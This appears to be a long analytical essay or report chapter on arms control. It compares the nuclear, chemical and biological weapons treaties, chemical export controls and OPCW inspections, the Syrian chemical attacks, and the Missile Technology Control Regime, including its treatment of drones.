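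The treaty's bargain probably matters most to states that could build a bomb with effort and would want one if their neighbours had it. Safeguards give such a state some evidence that its neighbours are abstaining too. This benefit is hard to measure because it consists of programmes that nobody started. It also depends on most members having no strong wish to cheat. Koch and colleagues quote a related paradox from the strategist Colin Gray, that workable arms control is available only to states that do not need it. The nuclear record is a little better than the paradox suggests. Inspectors exposed North Korea's false declaration, and the 2015 deal kept Iran far from a bomb for as long as both sides complied with it.

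On this evidence, controls on material delayed weapons programmes, often by a decade or more, and what happened during the delay depended on politics. In South Korea, material controls and political pressure worked together. President Park Chung-hee started a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, when he feared that American troops would leave, and arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France. The United States pressed both governments to cancel the sale and warned Park that the alliance itself was at risk. He gave up the plant in 1976. South Korea could not have built a replacement quickly, and Park needed American protection more than a bomb.

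## Chemical and biological weapons, from a ban on use to precursor schedules

Chemical and biological weapons come closer to a controlled comparison than anything in the nuclear record. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of both. Later treaties also banned possession, of biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, and define the weapons in much the same way. But only the chemical treaty requires industry to declare what it produces and admit inspectors. The comparison is imperfect because the weapons themselves differ and governments had reasons for leaving biological weapons uninspected.

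### The ban that failed at Ypres

In 1899, governments signed a declaration at The Hague promising not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. Alfred Thayer Mahan, the naval officer who spoke for the United States, refused to sign because he saw no sense in outlawing a weapon that nobody had built yet, and he thought gassing soldiers was no crueller than drowning sailors with a torpedo. Germany, France and Russia accepted the declaration, and Britain joined in 1907.

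Armies began testing the declaration's wording soon after war broke out in 1914. French troops used tear gas, and Germany fired shells that held shrapnel as well as an irritant, so that spreading gas was not their only object. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, Belgium, German soldiers opened nearly 6,000 cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of the gas over the French lines. German officials argued that a cylinder was not a projectile. Britain released chlorine at Loos that September. By 1918 the two sides had fired tens of millions of gas shells, which broke the declaration on any reading. Gas injured more than a million people in the war and killed about 90,000.

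The loophole was real, but it probably did not decide whether Germany used gas. Another Hague rule, against "poison or poisoned weapons", arguably covered the cylinders, and Germany used them anyway. The front was deadlocked, and Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry, so its generals could hope for a breakthrough before the enemy could respond in kind. The declaration did not limit that industry, which already made chlorine in bulk for peaceful purposes. To use it as a weapon, the army needed little more than cylinders and a favourable wind.

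### A pledge not to go first

At a 1925 conference in Geneva on the arms trade, the United States proposed a ban on exporting poison gas, which would have been an early supplier regime. Countries without a chemical industry objected that it would leave them vulnerable to countries that had one. The delegates agreed instead to ban the use of poison gas, and Poland persuaded them to include bacteriological weapons.

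The resulting Geneva Protocol forbids the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", similar liquids and materials, and "bacteriological methods of warfare". It closed the loophole about projectiles but left states free to develop, make and store these weapons. It also provided for no inspectors or penalties.

Dozens of states, among them France, Britain and the Soviet Union, joined the Geneva Protocol with reservations that bound them only towards other parties, and only until an enemy or an enemy's ally broke the rule. These reservations turned the Protocol into a pledge of no first use and gave every government a respectable reason to keep a stockpile for retaliation. The United States signed, but the Army's chemical branch, veterans and the chemical industry lobbied against the treaty, and the Senate did not approve it until the 1970s. Japan did not ratify it until 1970.

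Italy, which was bound by the Protocol, sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian troops and civilians in 1935 and 1936. Japan used gas repeatedly in China after 1937 and spread plague and other diseases there. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with similar weapons.

In Europe, however, armies that had prepared for gas warfare did not use gas on the battlefield during the Second World War, partly because they feared retaliation. Churchill warned in 1942 that Britain would gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union, and Roosevelt made a similar threat the next year. Germany had secretly produced thousands of tonnes of tabun, a nerve agent far deadlier than anything the Allies had. When Hitler asked about using it in 1943, Otto Ambros, a chemist who helped run the programme, told him that the Allies could probably make nerve agents too. In fact the Allies could not, and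 they did not learn of tabun until the war was almost over, so deterrence worked partly because Germany overestimated them.

Fear of retaliation does not fully explain the restraint. In 1940 British commanders planned to gas a German landing force on the beaches, which would have been first use. In 1944 Churchill asked for a study of gas attacks on Germany, and his planners advised against them, partly because contaminated ground would slow the Allied advance. The German army relied on horses, which are hard to protect from gas. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro, who compared gas with submarines and bombing, puts more weight on military culture, since most officers regarded gas as foreign to their way of fighting and prepared for it poorly. The Protocol's effect is the hardest to isolate, because it gave both sides a clear line, but the United States held to that line without having ratified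 the Protocol.

The restraint stopped at the battlefield. During the same years the Nazi state murdered well over a million people in gas chambers.

### A ban on germs without inspectors

Britain suggested in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately, because a chemical treaty would take much longer. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. His advisers considered them slow and unpredictable on a battlefield, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. They also worried that developing a cheap weapon of mass destruction might lead poorer states to copy it. Because the United States had decided to give up the weapons whatever others did, it could accept a treaty it could not verify.

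The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It is a weapon-type ban covering development, production, stockpiling and acquisition, and nearly 190 states now belong to it. Its general-purpose criterion defines a banned weapon by the purpose for which someone holds an agent, rather than by a list of forbidden germs. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) explains that everything relevant is prohibited unless it is held for a permitted purpose, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. A laboratory may keep a small sample of anthrax to test a vaccine, for example, but a tonne would be hard to justify on those grounds.

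The criterion keeps the ban up to date by covering pathogens that nobody has yet discovered. But it also makes compliance depend on intentions, and the treaty has no inspectorate to investigate them. A treaty member that suspects another of a violation may complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. Russia complained in 2022 about laboratories in Ukraine, and the council voted down its request for an investigation.

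The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the states that keep the signed text. Around the time it ratified the treaty, it set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that developed biological weapons. At its height, the whole Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. Soviet officials seem to have assumed that the Americans were cheating too.

In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Some Western scientists found that plausible, and no treaty body could inspect the site. Defectors later exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme, the largest known violation of the treaty, which had lasted nearly twenty years. One of them, Vladimir Pasechnik, had run a Biopreparat institute before he defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the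 programme in 1992, and an American team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson then mapped where the victims had been on the day of the leak. Most had been in a narrow band downwind of the plant.

In 1992 Russia agreed with Britain and the United States to allow visits to its biological sites, and Russian teams could visit American sites in return, including Pfizer plants. Russia never opened its main military laboratories, and the arrangement lapsed within a few years. The American government still says Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies.

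In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a verification protocol. States would have declared their biodefence laboratories and certain other sites, and inspectors would have visited some of these sites and investigated suspicious events. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks stopped that year. The US negotiator argued that the measures would not catch a determined cheat and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets.

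This is a severe case of the trade-off between detection and disclosure. A fermenter that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a crew can sterilise it in hours. An inspector would need deep access to tell which use it had been put to, and that access would reveal a drug company's most valuable processes. Inspections could also expose government secrets. Two months after the rejection, the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly copied a Soviet germ bomblet and assembled a small germ factory from commercial equipment. Officials called this defensive research, and it may well have been, but the general-purpose criterion turns on purpose, and a foreign inspector would have had to rely on the officials' own account of it.

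The members put verification back on the agenda in 2022, when they set up a working group that decides by consensus. By February 2026, according to CBW Events, they had agreed that a conference in 2027 should create another group to discuss compliance and verification, but not on what that group should cover. The chair's draft mentioned "possible legally-binding measures", and some delegations replied that effective verification had to be legally binding. The United States wanted to limit the subject to the ban itself and the duty to destroy existing weapons, while others also wanted to verify promises of technical cooperation.

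At the next round, in August, the United States again questioned the phrase "legally-binding", according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). By the end of that month delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 percent of the text, but any of them may reopen it if the whole package fails. Russia and Iran had raised objections in earlier sessions. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that export restrictions also divide the members, because some want easier access to biological technology while others insist on their right to refuse sales. The final session opens on 7 December 2026. Italy's ambassador, who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process "risks imploding". If delegates do agree, negotiators will only move on to discussing verification, a quarter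 of a century after the protocol collapsed.

### Iraq's suppliers

Iraq had been a party to the Geneva Protocol since 1931, but it began using mustard gas against Iran on a large scale in 1983 and added nerve agents in 1984. UN investigators confirmed the attacks in March of that year. The Security Council condemned chemical warfare in general terms but imposed no penalty, because most of its members feared an Iranian victory more than Iraq's use of gas. Iran made little or no use of chemical weapons in return. American intelligence later estimated that Iraqi gas had killed or injured more than 50,000 Iranians. In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja, killing several thousand civilians.

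At first, Iraq could not have done this alone. West German companies helped build its main chemical weapons complex, which Iraq presented as a pesticide factory. Traders in several Western countries sold it precursors, the chemicals used to make the finished agent. One of them, the Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat, shipped more than 1,000 tonnes of a precursor that the textile industry also uses. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted him of complicity in war crimes.

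After the UN findings, several governments restricted exports of such chemicals, but each drew up its own list, and Iraq could buy from whichever country had left a gap. In June 1985 Australia brought fifteen countries together in Brussels to align their rules. This became the Australia Group, which now has 42 member countries and the European Union. Members keep common lists, but each makes its own licensing decisions. If one refuses a sale, the others are supposed to consult it before making the same sale. The lists began with a few precursors and grew to include chemical plant equipment, pathogens and fermenters. Biological weapons therefore became subject to some input controls, but these covered only exports and involved no inspection of industry.

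The group came too late to stop Iraq, which already had its plants and was learning to make some precursors itself. Iraq's worst attacks came after 1985. Export controls also didn't cover domestic sales. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo bought its chemicals through front companies inside Japan and released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing more than a dozen people. For states still building up their arsenals, the controls made precursors more expensive and slower to obtain, though how much is uncertain. Britain admitted in 2014 that British companies had sold Syria several hundred tonnes of precursors in the mid-1980s. Syria went on to build a large arsenal.

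Iran and other developing countries have long complained that the group denies them legitimate technology. States made the same complaint when they objected to an export ban in 1925, and again in the biological weapons talks of 2026. A treaty that put the exporters' own factories under inspection was easier to defend.

### How the chemical convention works

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. Almost every state has joined, but Egypt, Israel and North Korea have not. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons (Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *CWC Text Excerpts*). The treaty permits no reservations to its main articles, so members have given up retaliation as well as first use. They must also destroy any chemical weapons and weapons plants they have.

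The convention's definition of a chemical weapon uses the same general-purpose criterion as the biological treaty. Under the text in the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament's *CWC*, every toxic chemical and precursor is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and has types and quantities that suit that purpose. The convention also added a way to check compliance by creating the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an inspectorate in The Hague with about 500 staff, whereas the biological convention has an office of about four people.

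Since nobody could inspect every chemical in commerce, the convention also lists certain chemicals in three schedules, which determine which plants must report and which may be inspected. A chemical's schedule depends roughly on its commercial use and its relevance to warfare, according to UK government (2016) guidance. Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also report, because their equipment could be switched to making more dangerous ones.

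| | What it covers | Declaration, from yearly amounts above | Inspection, from yearly amounts above |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Schedule 1** | Agents with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas | 100 g in most cases, and a state may hold at most 1 tonne in all | Every declared facility |
| **Schedule 2** | Some toxic chemicals and precursors with modest commercial use | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
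| **Schedule 3** | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| **Unscheduled organic chemicals** | Output of general chemical plants | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

The lists cover more chemicals than they have entries, because an entry can include a whole family of related compounds. By the end of 2023, members had declared 2,236 different scheduled chemicals, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* from NACWC, the Indian authority that administers the convention.

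Phosgene shows how the system handles a chemical with both military and industrial uses. It caused most of the gas deaths of the First World War, and manufacturers now use millions of tonnes of it a year, mainly to make plastics and foams. Suppose a British company makes 5,000 tonnes a year and uses it all on the same site. The company must report this production to its government, because the threshold in the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025) is 30 tonnes. The company declares the purpose and a range, here 1,000 to 10,000 tonnes, so that competitors cannot learn its exact output. The government then passes the declaration to The Hague.

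Because the plant makes more than 200 tonnes, the OPCW may inspect it. It picks such sites partly at random and gives at least five days' notice. The inspectors have up to a day on site. They tour the plant and compare the equipment with the declaration to check that it is the kind of plant its owner described, and they look in particular for any sign of Schedule 1 chemicals. The company may keep processes unrelated to the treaty confidential. This is a much looser check than nuclear safeguards, because nobody draws up a material balance for phosgene, and a few missing tonnes out of 5,000 would hardly show.

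If the company exports phosgene, another set of rules applies. Governments report their total trade in each Schedule 3 chemical with each country. The reporting threshold is 500 kg, according to Wallonia's *Schedule 3 products*, a Belgian regional guide. The OPCW compares the exporting country's figure with the importing country's. The two often disagree, usually because customs offices count differently, which makes diversions harder to notice. A buyer in a non-member state must certify that it will use the phosgene only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. Members may not sell Schedule 1 or Schedule 2 chemicals to non-members at all, which gave chemical companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join the treaty.

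Routine inspections cover only declared sites, the same weakness that Iraq exploited in the original nuclear safeguards. To address this, the convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member state, declared or not, and the accused state has no right to refuse. That state learns which site is targeted at least 12 hours before the team reaches the country. The OPCW's governing council can stop an inspection it considers abusive, but only by a three-quarters majority. At the site, the host may cover equipment and negotiate over which rooms the team enters, but it must then make a serious effort to resolve the suspicion another way.

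No state has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser has to reveal some of its intelligence and risks a counter-accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the host has had time to clean up, the suspect looks innocent. The United States weakened the provision further in 1998, when Congress passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. Some negotiators expected challenges to be rare, and an unused power can still deter. But in nearly thirty years, governments have openly accused each other of cheating without requesting an inspection, so a potential violator has little reason to expect one.

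### Stockpiles and inspections

The convention's clearest achievement is disarmament. Eight states declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents: Albania, India, Iraq, Libya, Russia, South Korea, Syria and the United States. Russia had about 40,000 tonnes and the United States almost 28,000. Both missed the final 2012 deadline because safe destruction was slow and expensive. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, and OPCW inspectors verified the work. Japan is still clearing munitions that its army left in China. It had destroyed 149,378 of 174,417 declared items by January 2026, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

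Inspectors were only part of the reason for this. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1990, as the Cold War was ending, to stop producing chemical weapons and make deep cuts in their stocks, most of which were ageing and which both by then regarded as a burden. Still, each could watch the other destroy its weapons, which Britain and the United States were never able to do with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

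The OPCW inspects industry less intensively. In 2025 it carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at general chemical plants and only 10 at Schedule 3 plants. Several hundred Schedule 3 plants are large enough to inspect, so at that rate the average one would wait decades for a visit. The organisation planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 but warned that travel costs and security restrictions might prevent it from completing them. In *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, Britain's representative, Rampling, called for a return to 241 a year.

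No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have uncovered a weapons programme. Inspections may deter states from misusing declared plants, or states that cheat may do so elsewhere. The known violations give some support to the second explanation. In 2018 attackers used a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in the English city of Salisbury. Russia, which denies responsibility for the attack, had never declared such agents, and negotiators had left them off the schedules. Members added them the following year.

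The general-purpose criterion covered Novichok before the schedules did. The same issue came up in February 2026, when five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin originally found in a South American frog. Epibatidine is not on any schedule, but the OPCW's head replied that any toxic chemical becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to kill, whether it comes from an animal or a laboratory. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026) reports that Britain later imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the two cases. The broad definition made both poisonings illegal, but declarations and inspections had given no warning of either.

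### How far the comparison goes

Chemical weapons have continued to be used in war while biological weapons have stayed rare, even though only the chemical convention has an inspection regime. This suggests that inspection is not what matters most. No state is confirmed to have used biological weapons on a battlefield since the biological convention came into force, whereas Erath (2026), in *Time To Fund the OPCW*, counts thousands of deaths from chemical weapons since 1993. CBW Events credits the biological convention, despite its weakness, with a major part in keeping biological weapons rare.

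The military usefulness of the two weapons probably explains more of the difference in their use than the treaties do. Gas acts within minutes and stays roughly where an army puts it, while disease takes days to work and may spread back to the attacker. Commanders therefore had less reason to use germs, which is also why governments in 1972 were willing to ban them without inspections. Because the weapon without inspections was already the less useful one, we can learn little about whether inspection works by comparing the number of attacks with each.

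Possession is a fairer test of the two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme under it and hid the programme for almost two decades. Russia and the United States dismantled the world's two largest chemical arsenals under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which did have inspections. The comparison is somewhat weakened because the chemical convention took effect after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Even so, inspectors could establish what had happened to the declared chemical stocks, and no one has been able to do that for the Soviet biological weapons.

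The chemical system would be difficult to copy for biology in any case. A chemical arsenal of military size requires tonnes of precursors, so a threshold in tonnes can cover the quantities that matter. But a pathogen multiplies, so a vial can be enough to start with. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, biotechnology is both hard to distinguish from weapons work and widely integrated, which leaves little that could be measured under a schedule.

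### Chlorine and the Syrian case

The chemical system has a similar problem with chlorine. The world makes around 90 million tonnes of it a year, for plastics, clean water and much else, so industry takes about a minute to produce the quantity that Germany released at Ypres. Schedule 3 of OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* lists four toxic chemicals, including phosgene but not chlorine. Listing chlorine would require declarations from waterworks and small factories everywhere, and these would reveal very little, because an attacker needs only a few cylinders. The general-purpose criterion makes it illegal to hold chlorine as a weapon, but outsiders can seldom prove that purpose until someone uses it in an attack.

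The gap became clear in Syria in August 2013, when rockets filled with sarin killed more than a thousand people, by American estimates, in Ghouta, a group of suburbs outside Damascus. It took a threat of American air strikes to start disarmament. Russia then helped arrange a deal under which President Bashar al-Assad's government joined the convention and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Ships carried the most dangerous material out of the country by June 2014, during a civil war, and few disarmament operations have removed so much so fast.

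Chlorine attacks became frequent that spring. Assad had lost most of his declared arsenal, but he could substitute chlorine, which any water company could buy. Helicopters dropped cylinders of it on rebel-held towns. The gas is heavier than air, so it sank into the basements where people were sheltering from conventional bombs. Tobias Schneider and Theresa Lütkefend of the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks in the war up to early 2019, most of them with chlorine, and attributed 98 percent of all the attacks to the government.

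Assad had also kept some of the arsenal. A sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed about 90 people in April 2017, and the United States bombarded the air base from which the aircraft had flown. OPCW experts had noticed inconsistencies in Syria's declaration by 2014, and over the years they opened 26 questions about it. Unlike the biological convention, the chemical convention gave inspectors a declaration to check and the right to ask about it, but they could not compel answers. OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General Under Agenda Item 6(C)* (2025) describes 11 years of obstruction by the former government.

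Enforcement was also weak. Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN-OPCW team that had blamed the Syrian government for several attacks. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russian opposition, to let the organisation itself name the perpetrators of attacks in Syria. In 2021 they took away Syria's vote. Neither step reversed the battlefield gains that the attacks had helped the government win.

The investigators have continued their work since rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. In January 2026 they found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped at least one pressurised cylinder on a cave system at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people. The OPCW called it part of a pattern of chemical attacks by the old government. By March the OPCW had resolved only 7 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration, and it reported that more than 100 sites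 might have been involved in the programme. Inspectors had visited 20 of them in a year, and samples from one contained a chemical warfare agent.

Access under the new government has produced results that years of pressure on Assad did not. On 9 July 2026 the OPCW's council restored Syria's rights by consensus, on a proposal sponsored by 67 states (Abdulghany, *The Restoration of Syria’s Institutional Rights*, 2026). It also approved a plan to destroy newly declared material, including ingredients for a nerve agent (Hiru News, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). In August inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs that Assad's government had never declared (Asharq Al-Awsat, *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons*, 2026). The Syrian state news agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile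 on 26 November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

Outside Syria, the OPCW has much less authority. Its experts have confirmed a riot control agent, CS, in samples from several Ukrainian battlefields. The convention lets police use CS domestically but forbids it as a method of warfare, so the violation again lies entirely in the use. Ukraine and Russia accuse each other, but the OPCW has no general mandate to say who is responsible. It also cannot open an investigation on its own initiative into the reports of chemical attacks in Sudan's civil war.

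Even a cooperative government can lose track of such weapons. In January 2026 inspectors went to a military base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders that might have counted as chemical weapons, but the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the next day that someone had removed them a month earlier and that a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. At the scrapyard, the inspectors found parts that may have come from the cylinders.

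## Export controls on missile technology

Export controls on nuclear and chemical goods work alongside treaties in which most buyers have promised not to build the weapons. No such treaty covers missiles, so most states may legally build and keep as many as they like. The main restraint on the spread of missiles is an agreement among suppliers, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Its record is therefore some of the best evidence of what a supplier agreement can do on its own.

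Karp's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* recounts that around 1980 more than two dozen countries were moving into long-range rocketry. Many relied on Scuds, short-range missiles that the Soviet Union had sold them, while Iraq and Libya bought technology in Europe. In April 1987 the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Italy, Japan and West Germany announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of common rules for their own exports. The regime now has 35 members, including Russia and India. It has no inspectors, no secretariat and no power to punish a member. The French foreign ministry circulates its papers, and members make decisions by consensus. Each government licenses its own exports, and the MTCR's published guidelines leave the decision to sell to that government's "sole and sovereign judgement".

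### The 300-kilometre line

The regime divides missile technology into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, together with their main subsystems, such as rocket stages, engines and guidance systems. Members apply a "strong presumption to deny" sales of these items, whatever the buyer's purpose. They make rare exceptions, but only if the buyer's government gives binding assurances about how it will use the item. They may not sell factories for Category I systems at all.

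Category II covers most of the components and materials, including propellant chemicals, navigation instruments, flight computers, test stands and radar-absorbing coatings. Most of these have other uses, so members judge each sale case by case. MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024), which lists the items in both categories, is 82 pages long. Since 2003, member governments must also require a licence for unlisted goods if they have told the exporter that the goods may be meant for a missile that could deliver weapons of mass destruction.

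Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, explained that the 500 kg threshold is about the weight of a fairly crude nuclear weapon, and the 300 km threshold is the strategic distance in the smallest regions where someone might use one. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector 2018) describes how members widened the rules after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found that Iraq had designed chemical and biological warheads, which can be much lighter than nuclear ones. The presumption against a sale now applies to a missile of any size if the seller believes the buyer wants it for weapons of mass destruction. Members also added missiles that fly 300 km with a payload under 500 kg to Category II.

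The line is less exact than it looks, because a rocket that carries less flies farther. A rough estimate of range is

range ≈ v² / g, where v = u × ln(m₀ / m₁) − losses

Here v is the missile's speed when its fuel runs out, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and u is the speed of the exhaust. The missile weighs m₀ at launch and m₁ after burning its propellant. Suppose a company offers a missile that weighs 1,000 kg empty and holds 3,000 kg of propellant. Its exhaust speed is 2,200 metres per second, and gravity and air resistance reduce the missile's final speed by about 500 metres per second. With an 800 kg warhead, its weight falls from 4,800 to 1,800 kg during the burn. It reaches about 1,660 metres per second and flies 280 km, which is short of the 300 km threshold. With a 500 kg warhead, the weight falls from 4,500 to 1,500 kg, the speed rises to about 1,920 metres per second, and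 the range becomes 375 km. The missile therefore belongs in Category I, regardless of the range the company advertises.

China advertised its M-11 missile as carrying about 800 kg over 280 km (both figures are invented). China was not a member of the regime, but it had promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and it said that selling the M-11 did not break that promise. In a joint statement with the United States in October 1994, China accepted that missiles should be judged by their inherent capability.

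Judging a missile's inherent capability requires some engineering analysis. The regime's definition of range assumes full tanks and ignores operating restrictions, so a seller cannot avoid the rule by promising that the buyer will only partly fill the tanks. But a buyer can rebuild a missile to fly farther. Iraq lengthened the Scud's tanks and lightened its warhead, which roughly doubled its range, and fired the modified missiles at Tehran in 1988.

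Space rockets are harder still to classify. MTCR (2017), a US government handbook for export officials, notes that a launcher built for satellites lighter than 500 kg might be able to carry more than 500 kg over a distance of 300 km. The guidelines include a promise not to impede national space programmes, yet MTCR's *Missile Technology Control Regime* describes launcher technology as "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile. India took the first stage of its Agni missile from a satellite launcher. A country building its first large rocket may use it both as a missile and to launch satellites, which the superpowers no longer did by the 1970s.

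### The Condor II

The regime's supporters most often cite the Condor II, a missile with a planned range of 1,000 km. Argentina's air force developed it in the 1980s with Egypt and Iraq. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Iraq was to fund the project. Argentina could not build the missile alone, so it depended on European companies for technology.

That dependence left the project exposed to export controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative concludes that the new regime and the collapse of the funding arrangement together cut off expertise and cash. In 1990 President Carlos Menem cancelled the contract with Consen, a group of European companies, and ended the project against the wishes of the air force. The Los Angeles Times article *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq* (1993) reported that Argentina surrendered the last missing parts that year under American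 pressure and asked for access to sensitive American technology in return. Argentina also joined the regime in 1993.

The Indian security scholar Waheguru Pal Singh Sidhu is more sceptical. He argues in the Arms Control Association's *LOOKING BACK* that the technology embargo was at most a contributing factor. Argentina had returned to civilian rule and was on better terms with its neighbours. Egypt was at peace with Israel and received about $2 billion a year in American aid. Iraq left to build its own missiles. Menem might well have cancelled the project without any export controls, since he wanted good relations with Washington and control over his air force. But the controls probably made the decision easier, because his engineers were struggling to finish the missile.

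North Korea was another of Egypt's suppliers. Egypt had sent it at least two Scuds to copy, and in exchange North Korea helped Egypt build its own, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Egypt’s Missile Efforts Succeed with Help from North Korea*.

### Suppliers outside the regime

North Korea later enlarged the Scud design into the Nodong, a missile with a range of more than 1,000 km. Iran and Pakistan bought it from North Korea without needing permission from any member of the Missile Technology Control Regime.

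China's record is more ambiguous. It promised to halt missile exports in 1992, 1994, 1998 and 2000, yet Chinese companies kept selling missile technology to Iran, Pakistan and others. Spector counts China's 1992 decision not to send M-11s to Pakistan among the regime's successes, but Karp writes that China delivered them in 1992 and 1993. American officials told Spector that Beijing was committed to its export rules but could not enforce them on so many companies. The regime has never admitted China, partly because of this history.

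Technology also leaked from member countries. Iraq's declaration to the United Nations in December 2002 listed nine American and seven British companies among the suppliers of its missile programme. Later research suggested that North Korea's missiles relied much more on Russian technology than analysts had thought, some of which may have been supplied after Russia joined the regime in 1995.

By 2018 India, Israel, Iran, North Korea and Pakistan all had ballistic missiles that could carry a nuclear warhead 1,200 km, and North Korea had tested one able to reach the western United States. In India the controls may even have backfired, because the government justified its missile programme partly as protection against foreign embargoes. India joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016 without giving up any missiles.

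The overall record was more encouraging. By Karp's count, about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental missiles in the late 1980s, and only four still were by 2012. Brazil, South Africa and Taiwan gave up large rocket programmes in the 1990s. Several east European countries destroyed their Scuds, partly to join the regime. Some of these gains were limited because Taiwan and South Korea shifted their effort to cruise missiles, which fly like small jet aircraft and which the regime has controlled much less effectively.

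### Separating the regime from American pressure

Nearly every country that gave up a missile programme was under American pressure, so a list of successes cannot show what the export rules achieved. Mistry's *Containing Missile Proliferation* compares ten countries, including Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Israel, India and Pakistan, as well as several Arab states. The export rules applied to almost all of them, so the rules alone cannot explain why some stopped and others continued. Most of the countries that stopped had changed governments, felt safer than before, or depended on the United States for trade or protection. Of those that continued, North Korea had little to lose from American displeasure, and Pakistan was more worried about India than about sanctions.

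Mistry finds that the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) thwarted several regional powers in its first decade, but that others went on to test medium-range missiles. Mistry's companion article, *Beyond the MTCR* (2003), concludes that the regime may weaken a state's determination for a while but cannot stop it from eventually building missiles.

The comparison cannot fully separate the regime's effect from that of American sanctions, because American law ties the two together. The president must cut off aerospace exports to any foreign organisation that trades in missile technology in breach of the regime's guidelines. In September 1991 the United States used this law against South Africa, which had imported missile technology from Israel. South Africa later gave up its missile and its space launcher. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (1993) attributes this to American economic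 leverage. But the guidelines set the standard that South Africa had violated, and without sanctions the violation would have had few consequences for it.

Membership was also a reward, and the United States often supported applicants only if they gave up Category I missiles. Brazil joined in 1995 after winning American help with its space programme. Karp takes such bargains as evidence that technical barriers were not decisive. Several countries that gave up long-range missiles continued to develop space launchers, so they still had the know-how. In his view they gave up the missiles because they had come to accept that such weapons should not spread, and because they wanted good relations with the West. If he is right, the regime worked partly through a shared norm and the appeal of membership, and denying components can achieve less than the regime's record suggests.

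### Rules for missiles applied to drones

The regime has covered uncrewed aircraft, or drones, since 1987, when militaries used them mainly as targets and for reconnaissance. Someone could load a large one with explosives and use it as a cruise missile. Aircraft with pilots were exempt, even those able to carry nuclear bombs, such as the F-16 fighter. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large American drone, fell into Category I even though it returns to base after firing its missiles. The regime measures range one way at the most economical speed, so any heavy drone that can circle for a day easily exceeds 300 km.

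The United States sold Reapers to a few allies but refused several Arab governments. China, which is outside the regime, sold armed drones to some of those governments. Turkey is a member, but its popular Bayraktar TB2 carries only about 150 kg, far below the Category I threshold, so the strictest rule did not cover it. American manufacturers were losing sales to both countries.

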